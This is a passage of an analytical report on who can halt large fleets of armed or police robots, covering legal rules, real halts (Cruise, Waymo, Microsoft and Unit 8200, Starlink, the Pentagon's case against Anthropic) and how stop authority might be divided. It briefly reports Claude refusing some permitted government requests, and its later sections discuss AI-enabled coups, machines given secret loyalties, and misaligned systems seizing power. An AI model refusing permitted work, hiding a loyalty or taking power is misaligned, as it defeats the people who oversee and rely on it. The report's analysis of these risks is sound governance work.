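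The Act allows suppliers to test listed high-risk systems in real conditions before release, normally with the consent of the people involved. Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but they must then have no negative effect on those people. That condition rules out a canary release in which machines grip people, though it could allow a shadow run.

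In the United States, no federal law appears to deal specifically with police robots. The Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable seizures, and since *Graham v. Connor* (1989) courts have judged police use of force by what a reasonable officer would have done in the same situation. It is unclear how they would apply this test if no officer decided to use force.

Courts can order a police force to stop a practice, but victims may struggle to get such an order. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), the Supreme Court refused one to a man whom officers had choked during a traffic stop, because he could not show that they were likely to choke him again. If a robot seized someone because its detector misidentified his umbrella as a rifle, he would face the same obstacle. He might have a better case if he could prove that the detector made this error with that umbrella every time.

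Since 2022, California has required an elected body, such as a city council, to approve a police force's policy for using military equipment and to review that approval every year. The law covers remotely piloted drones and ground vehicles, though a robot that steers itself may not count as remotely piloted. The council can end the use of equipment the law covers. In many other places, the only specific rule is the department's own policy, like the one in New York, and the department can rewrite it.

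The Red Cross warns that if armies develop autonomous weapons that target people, police forces may adopt them too. Human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and the Red Cross thinks these weapons would probably not meet that standard. By that argument, police should not use them at all, and a staged rollout would not make them lawful.

### No canary and no time limit

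The table compares the main texts on the points that matter most for a large fleet.

| Text | Required halt | Staged fielding or canary | Time limit for stopping | Halt by an authority outside the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention VIII (1907) | Unanchored mine becomes harmless by itself | No | One hour after control ends | No |
| Amended Protocol II (1996) | Scattered anti-personnel mine destroys or disables itself | No | 30 days, with a backup by 120 | No |
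| UN draft, December 2025 | Deactivation, self-deactivation or both | No | "Timely" | No |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Weapon breaks off or consults an operator outside its limits | No | No figure | No |
| Coons–Reed bill (2026) | The same, plus a means to deactivate | No | No figure | No, but a committee can block one exemption beforehand |
| EU AI Act | Stop button and safe state | No | No figure for the button | Yes, but not for military systems |

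None of these rules requires an operator to make a change on a few machines before the rest. Several require testing, which is valuable but catches different faults than a staged rollout does. An armed service could comply fully with Directive 3000.09, test an update thoroughly, and then install it on 10,000 drones in one night.

The rules on reviewing changes also let the operator decide what counts as a significant modification. An army that classed a new target list as data, as CrowdStrike did with its faulty file, might send it out without a review.

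Only the mine treaties set time limits, which run from when someone lays the mine or loses control of it. For a fleet still in contact with its operator, no text limits the time between the decision to stop and the last machine stopping. Amended Protocol II shows that governments can agree on figures for one class of weapon, including the share that may fail to stop. A single time limit for all weapons would make little sense, since a missile may fly for two minutes and a patrol robot may work all day. A law could also require each operator to state its own halt time and prove it in drills.

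Among these rules, only the EU's give outside regulators the power to stop a running fleet. The others leave that power with the organisation that runs the fleet, and even the investigations in the UN draft are "internal mechanisms". Internal control depends on commanders learning of the harm and wanting to end it. It can fail even when the people in charge know of a problem, as when the officials who ran Australia's Robodebt scheme continued it despite having evidence of the fault.

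## Who has halted such deployments so far, and what happened?

Nobody has had to halt a large fleet of armed or police robots, because none exists yet. The nearest cases involve driverless taxis, a network of face-recognising cameras, and the satellite links, cloud storage and AI models that armed forces use. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits for driverless cars, so it can take a company's fleet off the road without the company's consent, a power that the military rules leave out. It has taken Cruise's whole fleet off the road and Waymo's off freeways.

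### Cruise and Waymo in California

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran over her. Its software then classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the taxi over, which engineers had designed as the safe response. The woman was still under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries, some of which the pullover probably caused.

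Cruise's staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection and had decided to rely on it instead of describing the dragging themselves. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting. The DMV learned of it from another government agency, received the full footage on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately.

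The DMV spent 11 days without the most important fact and then 11 more deciding what to do about it. Once it decided, carrying out the halt took almost no time.

Those 22 days probably put few people at risk. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that its software would cause a similar serious crash once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about five million driverless miles by then. But a regulator that gets most of its evidence from an operator has little to rely on once it stops trusting that operator. Cruise was under investigation when it made this estimate, and the DMV had also accused it of misrepresenting the safety of its cars.

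The DMV had tried a milder measure first. In August 2023, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the company agreed at the DMV's request to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. This reduced the public's exposure, but every car still on the road could make the faulty manoeuvre.

The suspension had no end date, and Cruise could have applied to have it lifted, but the company never resumed driverless service. Its chief executive resigned within a month, it then cut about a quarter of its staff, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

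The DMV acted sooner and more narrowly with Waymo. Three of the company's cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November 2026, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On another freeway, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways. The ban covers both driverless testing and the commercial service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

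The DMV acted before anyone was hurt. Waymo told Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, that the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV replied, in effect, that the cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts this as the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in the state in 2026, so the first had not solved the problem. The DMV was acting on near misses, which Bishop and colleagues recommend watching as leading indicators.

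Acting within six days may have been easier because Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on city streets, whereas the suspension of Cruise closed its whole Californian service. Two cases aren't enough to establish this, and another possible reason is that work-zone incursions on a public freeway are much harder to conceal than the last seconds of a video.

California's authority ends at the state line, but the same software drives the cars in other states. Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide, in all five of the operating areas that had it, out of 13 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cruise had stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the DMV's order. Both companies did so voluntarily, and either could have kept driving in Arizona if it had believed the regulator was wrong.

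### A police chief's e-mail in New Orleans

For about two years, police officers in New Orleans received phone alerts when a camera matched someone's face to a watchlist. The network of more than 200 cameras belonged to Project NOLA, a private non-profit. A 2022 city ordinance allowed the police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, so scanning every passer-by probably broke it.

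On 8 April 2025 the police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, e-mailed Project NOLA to turn off the alerts until she was sure they complied with the law. She later told the Washington Post that a captain had noticed the problem during a review. The newspaper was already investigating the alerts and published its findings on 19 May. The reporters' questions might have prompted the review, or the captain might have raised the problem without them. Only people inside the department could say which, and they have a reason to credit the captain.

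Kirkpatrick needed no permission or new technology to stop the alerts, but her order covered only those sent to her own officers, and Project NOLA's cameras kept scanning faces. In mid-May, when ten men escaped from the city's jail, the network spotted two of them in the French Quarter and helped the state police catch one. Supporters of the system could fairly argue that a complete halt would have prevented this help. That summer, city council members were considering an ordinance to make live alerts legal.

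An equivalent order for a patrol-robot fleet would stop the robots from reporting suspects to the city police, but not to any other agency.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

A supplier can halt a deployment by withdrawing something the deployment depends on. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes.

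Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military that May and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. But the company promises not to read what its customers store, so it had little chance of finding any. After the reports, it brought in an outside law firm and searched its own records, such as accounts and internal messages, without opening the recordings. The records supported parts of the reports. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for the unit. He acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not obtain.

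The decision came 50 days after publication. The Guardian reported that by then the unit had moved its data, up to 8,000 terabytes, out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official said the withdrawal had not harmed the military's capabilities. Officials usually make such claims, but the Guardian's account, if right, supports this one. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, which probably continued. The company also kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

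A seven-week public investigation gives a customer time to find another supplier, and in this case the data was moved before the investigation ended. A customer would find it much harder to replace the software in a fleet of robots built around one company's product, so the same decision could have a far larger effect.

### The reported Starlink cut-off

Starlink, a satellite network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, carries much of the Ukrainian army's communications, including links to its drones. In July 2025 Reuters reported, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told an engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in late September 2022. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, including some in the Kherson region. Drones watching Russian troops lost their links, and artillery crews struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military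 official said that an attempt to encircle Russian forces at Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine took the town later.

SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Musk had written a few months earlier that Starlink would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine. The sources were unnamed, so the evidence is much weaker than in the other cases, though several people described the same order and its effects at the front.

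People often confuse this episode with another from the same month. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had turned off coverage near Crimea to prevent a Ukrainian sea-drone attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused a request to activate it. Isaacson accepted the correction. A refusal and a cut-off had much the same result for the drones' operators, but only a cut-off takes away coverage that soldiers already rely on.

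If Reuters is right, Musk acted because he feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. He was making a judgement about the war, not responding to an equipment fault. Troops lost their Starlink connections without warning in the middle of an operation. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced that it had contracted with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, which at least gave a government a contract to enforce.

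### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The fear that a supplier might switch off its product in battle became a legal argument in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, partly because it thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare.

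The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

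Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations. The government said in a March court filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, that the company might do so if it felt its "red lines" were being crossed. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

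Anthropic told the appeals court that it could not do what the government feared, because it has no "kill switch" and no view of its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic*. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the Californian case, found that the government had not rebutted the evidence for this. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a deployed copy of Claude. To update it, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to install it. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had backed away from its claim about access to deployed models.

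Anthropic can still affect what a model does by training it, before delivery, to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. For the Pentagon, such a refusal resembles a latent fault, because it has no effect until someone gives the model a task it will refuse, and tests before deployment will find it only if they include that task. The government therefore had a real concern about reliability, but it would apply to any supplier that trains its models to refuse tasks, and it is very different from a concern that a company might shut off its model during a battle.

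### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that the designation under this law was unlawful. She reasoned that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur, and that the government had shown no basis for expecting it to become one. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond before designating it.

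The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its function. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. He also cited the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a continuing operation overseas. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

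According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. It therefore did not need to find that the company had a kill switch. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but held that motive was irrelevant under this law. Stanciuc's *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority left the president and the defence secretary to judge which risk was worse.

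Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), dissented. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label (Bot Mutiny).

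The rulings conflict largely because the laws differ, but the judges also read the facts differently. Judge Lin saw punishment for criticism, while the majority in Washington saw a customer rejecting a supplier over a contract term. All the evidence supports Anthropic's claim that it could not have stopped a deployed model. The majority's argument about future versions is harder to dismiss, because a new version could bring a new refusal. The Pentagon can test each new version first, which reduces that risk but doesn't remove it.

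On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

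### Who stopped Claude, and how fast

Despite the argument about suppliers, only the customer, the federal government, halted anything in this dispute. Some civilian agencies acted within hours. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to stop using it.

Allowing six more months of use contradicted the armed forces' warning that Claude might fail in the middle of a battle, as Anthropic pointed out in court. The most likely explanation is that the armed forces depended on Claude and judged a sudden stop more dangerous than six more months of that risk. An operator of armed machines would often face the same choice, because it may have no replacement ready when it comes to distrust a component.

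The government-wide ban lasted 27 days before Judge Lin suspended it on 26 March. The military exclusion under the 2018 law remained, and in April the appeals court refused to suspend it. The court gave more weight to the danger of judges managing military technology during a war than to one company's financial losses. Anthropic had told Judge Lin that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it.

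### A government order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* gives these dates and treats such interventions as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order in June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

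A week earlier, Trump had signed the memorandum meant to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that American forces depend on. The two measures are compatible, since the memorandum restrains suppliers and the later measure gives an order to one. Together they let the government stop a supplier's models while preventing the supplier from stopping those the government uses.

An order like this works quickly when the supplier runs the model on its own servers, because the supplier can cut off every customer at once without access to their machines. A hospital and a weapons maker that used the same model would both lose it, whatever the reason for the order. A copy already installed on a closed military network would keep running, because Anthropic cannot reach it.

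### How the halts compare

| Halt | Who ordered it | Means | Delay | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | State regulator | Suspended permits | 22 days after the crash | Yes, driverless service never returned |
| Waymo, November 2026 | State regulator | Barred one type of road | Six days after cars entered the closure | In force when announced on 17 November |
| New Orleans, April 2025 | Police chief | E-mail to the camera network | About two years after the alerts began | Only for the city's police |
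| Unit 8200, September 2025 | Supplier | Disabled services | 50 days after publication | Yes, but the unit had reportedly moved its data |
| Starlink, September 2022 (disputed) | Supplier's owner | Cut coverage | Unclear | Temporary, according to the report |
| Claude in US agencies, February 2026 | Customer | Banned purchases and use | One day to order, up to 180 to remove | Partly, after conflicting rulings |
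| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | National government | Export controls | Unclear | For 19 days |

The delays are measured from different starting points, so they are only roughly comparable, but they are long for a robot fleet. The subtler bad update in the earlier example causes 20 wrongful uses of force a day, so there would be 120 before a halt at six days and 1,000 before a halt at 50 days. In the gross failure, where every encounter goes wrong, there would be more than a million cases before even the six-day halt. People outside the operator can correct a persistent fault this way, but stopping a sudden one requires an automatic trip or someone already on duty.

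In five of the seven cases, the decision to halt came from outside the organisation running or using the system. The exceptions were the Pentagon, which was dropping a supplier over a contract, and the New Orleans police, who were facing questions from reporters. Only four of the halts (Cruise, Waymo, New Orleans and Unit 8200) followed signs that a system was harming people, endangering them or breaking the law. In each of these four, outsiders had supplied some of the evidence or were already looking for it, including another government agency, a driver with a phone, and journalists.

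These seven cases don't show that operators rarely stop themselves, because all seven are here because they became famous, and a halt is more likely to become famous if it involves a dispute. Suppose operators order 90 of every 100 halts and outsiders order ten, and newspapers report one in 50 of the operators' halts and half of the outsiders'. The public would then hear of about two halts by operators and five by outsiders, and would wrongly conclude that outsiders order most of them.

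Operators do halt deployments without outside pressure. CloudKitchens blocked more than 1,100 bad releases in a single quarter, and hardly anybody outside the company would have noticed. But those were new versions of ordinary software, which are easy to stop. It is much harder for an agency to decide to stop a system it already relies on and has publicly defended, and we can infer little from blocked releases about how often agencies do that.

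The list also omits harmful systems that nobody stopped, or that somebody stopped very late, as happened with Robodebt. To estimate how often operators halt deployments on their own initiative, a researcher would need to list deployments with known faults, halted or not, and find out who knew about each fault and when. Companies and police forces hold most of those records. Regulators could begin by requiring robotaxi operators to report every halt as well as every crash.

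## How should the authority to halt be divided?

A city that buys 10,000 patrol robots has to decide who may stop them. Existing military rules mostly leave that to whoever runs the machines. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a paper on military AI agents, argues that years of UN talks and national strategies have established the principle of human control but haven't settled who carries it out or what happens when a control fails. Its framework divides the work of preventing, detecting and correcting failures among five institutions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers an "Off Switch" for AI development as a whole, and lists who should hold it and how to secure it against illegitimate power grabs as open research questions.

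### Six possible holders

Five criteria seem to matter most for patrol robots or an armed fleet:

- Speed. In the gross failure, the robots wrongly grip 139 people a minute.
- Information. The holder has to learn of the harm, and ideally of the version that caused it.
- Independence from whoever gains if the machines keep running.
- Resistance to capture, meaning that it is hard to bribe the holder, threaten them or replace them with an ally.
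- Accountability for wrongful stops, which can also cost lives.

These criteria conflict because the people who learn of harm first usually work for the organisation causing it, while people with no stake in the machines often learn of it from news reports.

| Holder | Speed | Information | Independence | Resistance to capture | Accountability for a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator on the spot | Seconds | One street | Low | Low | Discipline by superiors |
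| Commander | Minutes | Whole fleet, through reports | Low | Depends on who can dismiss them | Police or military law |
| Vendor | Minutes, if it has a link | The software and other customers' faults | Mixed | Low, since its owner can decide alone | Contract |
| Regulator | Days or weeks | Mostly what the operator reports | Fairly high | Medium | Courts |
| Court or legislature | Weeks to years | What the parties bring | High | High, until a ruler replaces the members | Appeals or elections |
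| Automatic trigger | Seconds | Only what it counts | Depends on who sets it | Immune to bribes, open to tricks | None of its own |

An officer standing beside a robot can see that it has mistaken an umbrella for a rifle and stop it at once. But she can't tell whether the fault affects only that robot or the whole fleet, and her superiors may punish her for a needless stop. She should be able to stop the robot in front of her, and the system should count each stop towards a fleet-wide alarm.

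A commander sees more, but their career usually depends on the machines' success. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, commanders must now answer for AI target recommendations that they neither built nor reviewed and cannot fully audit, and they have ninety seconds to decide. Few people would find a subtle fault in that time. The authority to halt is also weak if a superior can overrule the person who holds it, as the manager of the Robodebt rollout discovered.

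The vendor understands the software best, but authority to halt the fleet would give it a great deal of power. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, argues that robotic warfare is shifting the source of state power from citizens to firms. He describes a Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 in which soldiers piloted armed ground vehicles and drones, with no Ukrainian on the battlefield. The White House memorandum of June 2026 already denies suppliers to American forces an off switch. A city could do the same to its vendor but require it to give warnings. The vendor should also warn the regulator, because a customer that wants to carry on can ignore a warning.

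A regulator's power to stop a fleet depends on its legal reach and its budget. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010, the US offshore regulator began citing contractors as well as leaseholders. The Chemical Safety Board (2016), a federal accident investigator, reports that the drilling industry denied the regulator had this authority. Congressional appropriators told the regulator to explain its authority before spending money on the expansion. A law on robot fleets would therefore need to name everyone the regulator can order to stop, including the vendor and any contractor that runs the control centre.

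Courts and legislatures are too slow to respond to a sudden failure, but they are better placed than the others to decide whether a fleet should run and on what terms.

Only the automatic trigger is fast enough to limit a gross failure to a few dozen people. Nobody can bribe it, but whoever sets its threshold can disable it by raising the limit from 20 grips in ten minutes to 20,000. Changing the threshold should therefore be at least as hard as getting the key. Nobody can meaningfully try or jail an AI agent, as *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out, so the people who chose the threshold would have to answer for the trigger's mistakes.

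### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Since no holder meets all five criteria, several could have the power to stop the fleet, while others decide whether it restarts. The two decisions need different evidence because a halt has to come before anyone understands the fault, whereas a restart can usually wait for an explanation.

For a city, a needless stop also does far less harm than a mistaken restart. In the earlier example, an hour without robots allows about 0.4 of an injury, while an hour of the gross failure harms more than 8,000 people. It would be sensible to treat a restart like any other change and begin with 100 robots, which would expose a gross failure within a minute or two.

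Factories provide the best-known precedent for an easy stop. In Toyota's system, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. It starts again as soon as they have fixed the problem, so the system is not a precedent for making restarts difficult.

The US rules for offshore oil and gas make restarting a little harder. Anyone on the facility may stop work that threatens death, serious injury or significant environmental harm, without fear of reprisal (OSHAcademy, *Introduction to SEMS II*). Anyone who receives the order must comply immediately (CustomsMobile). Work may restart only once the person with ultimate authority on the facility finds that the danger has gone (FindLaw, *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*). That person must record the decision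 in writing, but usually works for a company that loses money while the rig is idle.

People are unlikely to use a right to stop work if they expect to lose their jobs for it. In the Chemical Safety Board's *Final Statement on Reconsidering R15*, a board member cites evidence from the Deepwater Horizon investigation that workers were reluctant to report hazards and had no whistleblower protection. The board had recommended a specific process for workers to seek redress for retaliation, including retaliation for stopping work (Chemical Safety Board, *Status Change Summary*, 2017). But it withdrew its worker-participation recommendations in November 2017 by three votes to one (Barab, *CSB Withdraws Deepwater Horizon Worker Participation Recommendations*, 2017). A police officer who stopped a robot during an arrest would need at least the protection that the board first proposed.

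Offshore regulators can also stop work from outside. Under eCFR's *When may BSEE order a suspension?*, the regulator may suspend activity on a renewable-energy lease if it poses an imminent threat of serious harm. The copy in CustomsMobile's *When may BSEE order a suspension?* shows that the regulator may then require a site study before work resumes. For seabed prospecting, the rule in FindLaw's *When may BOEM require me to stop activities under this part?* makes even a spoken stop order binding immediately, with written confirmation to follow. Together, these rules come close to what a regulator of robots would need, which is the power to order a stop by telephone and require evidence before a restart.

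Drug trials show how to give the evidence to an independent body. In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, so the doctors can't compare the two groups. A monitoring board with no stake in the drug sees the results as they come in. In 1989 such a board recommended stopping two drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. In the first published results, 56 of 730 heart patients on the drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, which was why doctors prescribed them, so the board would have missed the deaths if it had tracked only heartbeats.

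Clinical trial monitoring boards are a useful model, since they act to stop harm already under way, and a trial that ends because of harm rarely resumes. But they usually only recommend, and the trial's sponsor decides. They also meet at intervals, so they would suit subtle faults but be too slow for gross failures. American rules require an independent monitoring committee when researchers test emergency treatments on patients who cannot consent, and people whom a robot stops in the street are in a similar position.

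Nuclear controls make it hard to begin using force. The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with an American nuclear weapon, and two officers in a launch centre must act together to send a launch command. The coded locks on bombs date from 1962, when President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe. None of these controls helps after a launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight. They are a good model for restarting a fleet but a bad one for halting it, since requiring two officers to agree before robots let go of people would make force harder to stop. They also don't bind the person at the top, since the US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

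For patrol robots, any one of the automatic trip, the shift commander or a duty officer at the regulator could disable every gripper. Restarting them would need written reasons and agreement from both the police and the regulator. An air defence battery would need different terms, because a missile might arrive before two bodies could agree to restart it.

### Vetoes, bribes and coups

Anyone with the right to stop an armed fleet can block lawful defence. If parliament has voted to defend a border and one inspector can switch off the drones there, the inspector can overrule parliament, and soldiers may die as a result. The inspector might make an honest mistake, or an enemy might have bribed her or kidnapped her son.

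A halt can also help a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. Plotters with a key that stops the government's robots could do this without controlling the fleet. They would only need to keep it still for an afternoon while soldiers loyal to them took the parliament and the television station. A hacker could do the same with a stolen key. One commenter on the report fears hackers as much as leaders, because many more people could attempt the theft.

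Designers can offer four replies, which work to different degrees.

The inspector's key might be narrow in scope, disabling only one function, one district, or only attacks without a human pilot. This largely answers the objection about defence, because the rest of the force can go on fighting. It does little against a coup, because a key that covers only force used at home still covers the robots that would have to defend the parliament.

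A stop ordered by one person could expire automatically after an hour, so that a mistaken or corrupt inspector can't disarm a city for a week. But coups can succeed within hours, and a ruler who wants the machines running can wait for the stop to expire. Expiry also conflicts with the principle that restarting should be hard, because the machines start using force again if nobody acts. When the hour is up, a city could instead require the second body to vote on restarting, and keep the grippers off until it does. Restarting by default might be reasonable for an air defence battery.

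If the city publishes a log of who stopped the fleet, when and why, whoever holds the authority to halt has to defend a wrongful stop, and a bribe becomes harder to hide. The log doesn't help while the fleet is stopped. An army would also have to delay publication, or its enemy would learn that the drones were off.

Requiring a second body to confirm a stop makes malicious stops less likely but lets more real faults through. Suppose six people or bodies can each stop the fleet, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance every year of giving in to a bribe or a threat. The chance of at least one malicious stop is then about 26 per cent a year. If any stop needs two of the six, it falls to about 3 per cent. But if each of the six notices a given fault half the time, at least one will notice in 98 per cent of cases, while at least two will in only 89 per cent, and the second may take an hour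 to reach. Confirmation therefore suits the decision to extend a stop better than the decision to begin one.

None of these fully answers the coup objection. Splitting the armed forces into several fleets with separate keys would help more, because plotters would have to capture several keys at once. But dictators also divide their forces, so that no single force can remove them. Political scientists call this counterbalancing, which *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) defines as fragmenting the coercive apparatus. Separate fleets protect the public only if they answer to different people.

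### A ruler who wants the harm

Release engineering assumes that the operator regrets the damage, but a ruler who wants to frighten his opponents may see wrongful seizures as a benefit.

A ruler could skip the stages by declaring an emergency and using the emergency channel that even well-run companies keep to all their machines. He could also follow every stage and use them to improve his methods. His officials might try two ways of breaking up a demonstration in different districts, compare how quickly each one empties the streets, and extend the more frightening version to the rest of the country. The canary, the control group and the statistics would all work as designed. If he holds the only key to the halt mechanism, he can also switch off any machines that protect his opponents, while they can't switch off his.

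Rulers have always had to worry that their armed forces might refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that a government cannot antagonise its security forces too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, distinguishes two forms of military disloyalty. An army can stage a coup, or it can do nothing to protect the ruler from a popular uprising.

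Soldiers and police sometimes refrain from using force against protesters, but this restraint can't be relied on. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces assembled to stop them held back. In Beijing earlier that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators. The army replaced him, and the crackdown went ahead.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could weaken the restraint:

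- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with machines that are loyal to him alone.
- Someone with access to the development process could give the machines a secret loyalty that shows only when they are able to act on it. This would be a deliberate latent fault, so a canary would probably miss it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the strongest systems and use them to design weapons, plan the coup or hack into the army's robots.

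*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) extends the worry to ordinary policing. If AI agents enforced every law perfectly, people could no longer resist an unjust law through civil disobedience, and whoever controlled the agents would gain unprecedented legal power.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* takes the opposite view, that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. It argues that states keep people in line by threatening punishment, and that "machine loyalty" isn't real loyalty because the threat doesn't work on machines. It adds that the technology spreads easily and leaves many citizens unemployed and angry. The danger to dictators is real, since they could lose control of their own robots. But this does little to protect demonstrators, because a machine without loyalty would also have no pity for them, and the ruler would need it to obey only until the demonstration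 was over.

### What the critics of the coup report add

One group of critics asks whether preventing coups could make an AI takeover more likely. Suppose a human takeover would destroy 10 per cent of the value of the future and an AI takeover nearly all of it. If the human takeover would rule out an AI takeover that was otherwise more than 10 per cent likely, then, on this view, stopping the human would make things worse. A reply in the same discussion disputes that a human takeover would prevent an AI one. Someone attempting a coup has to trust AI systems with enormous power, and he can't easily ask other people to watch them because most people oppose him. Misaligned systems would therefore find it easier to seize power for themselves. The reply is fairly persuasive for halts in particular, because a switch held by several institutions can stop a machine whether it is obeying a usurper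 or acting on its own.

A more troubling criticism comes from a commenter who suggests that, in a cynical world, leaders would respond to the warning by appointing their allies to supervise the AI laboratories. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* raises a similar concern that government oversight of AI companies might prevent a company from seizing power but make it easier for officials to do so. It also warns that publicising the danger could lead ambitious people to consider seizing power themselves.

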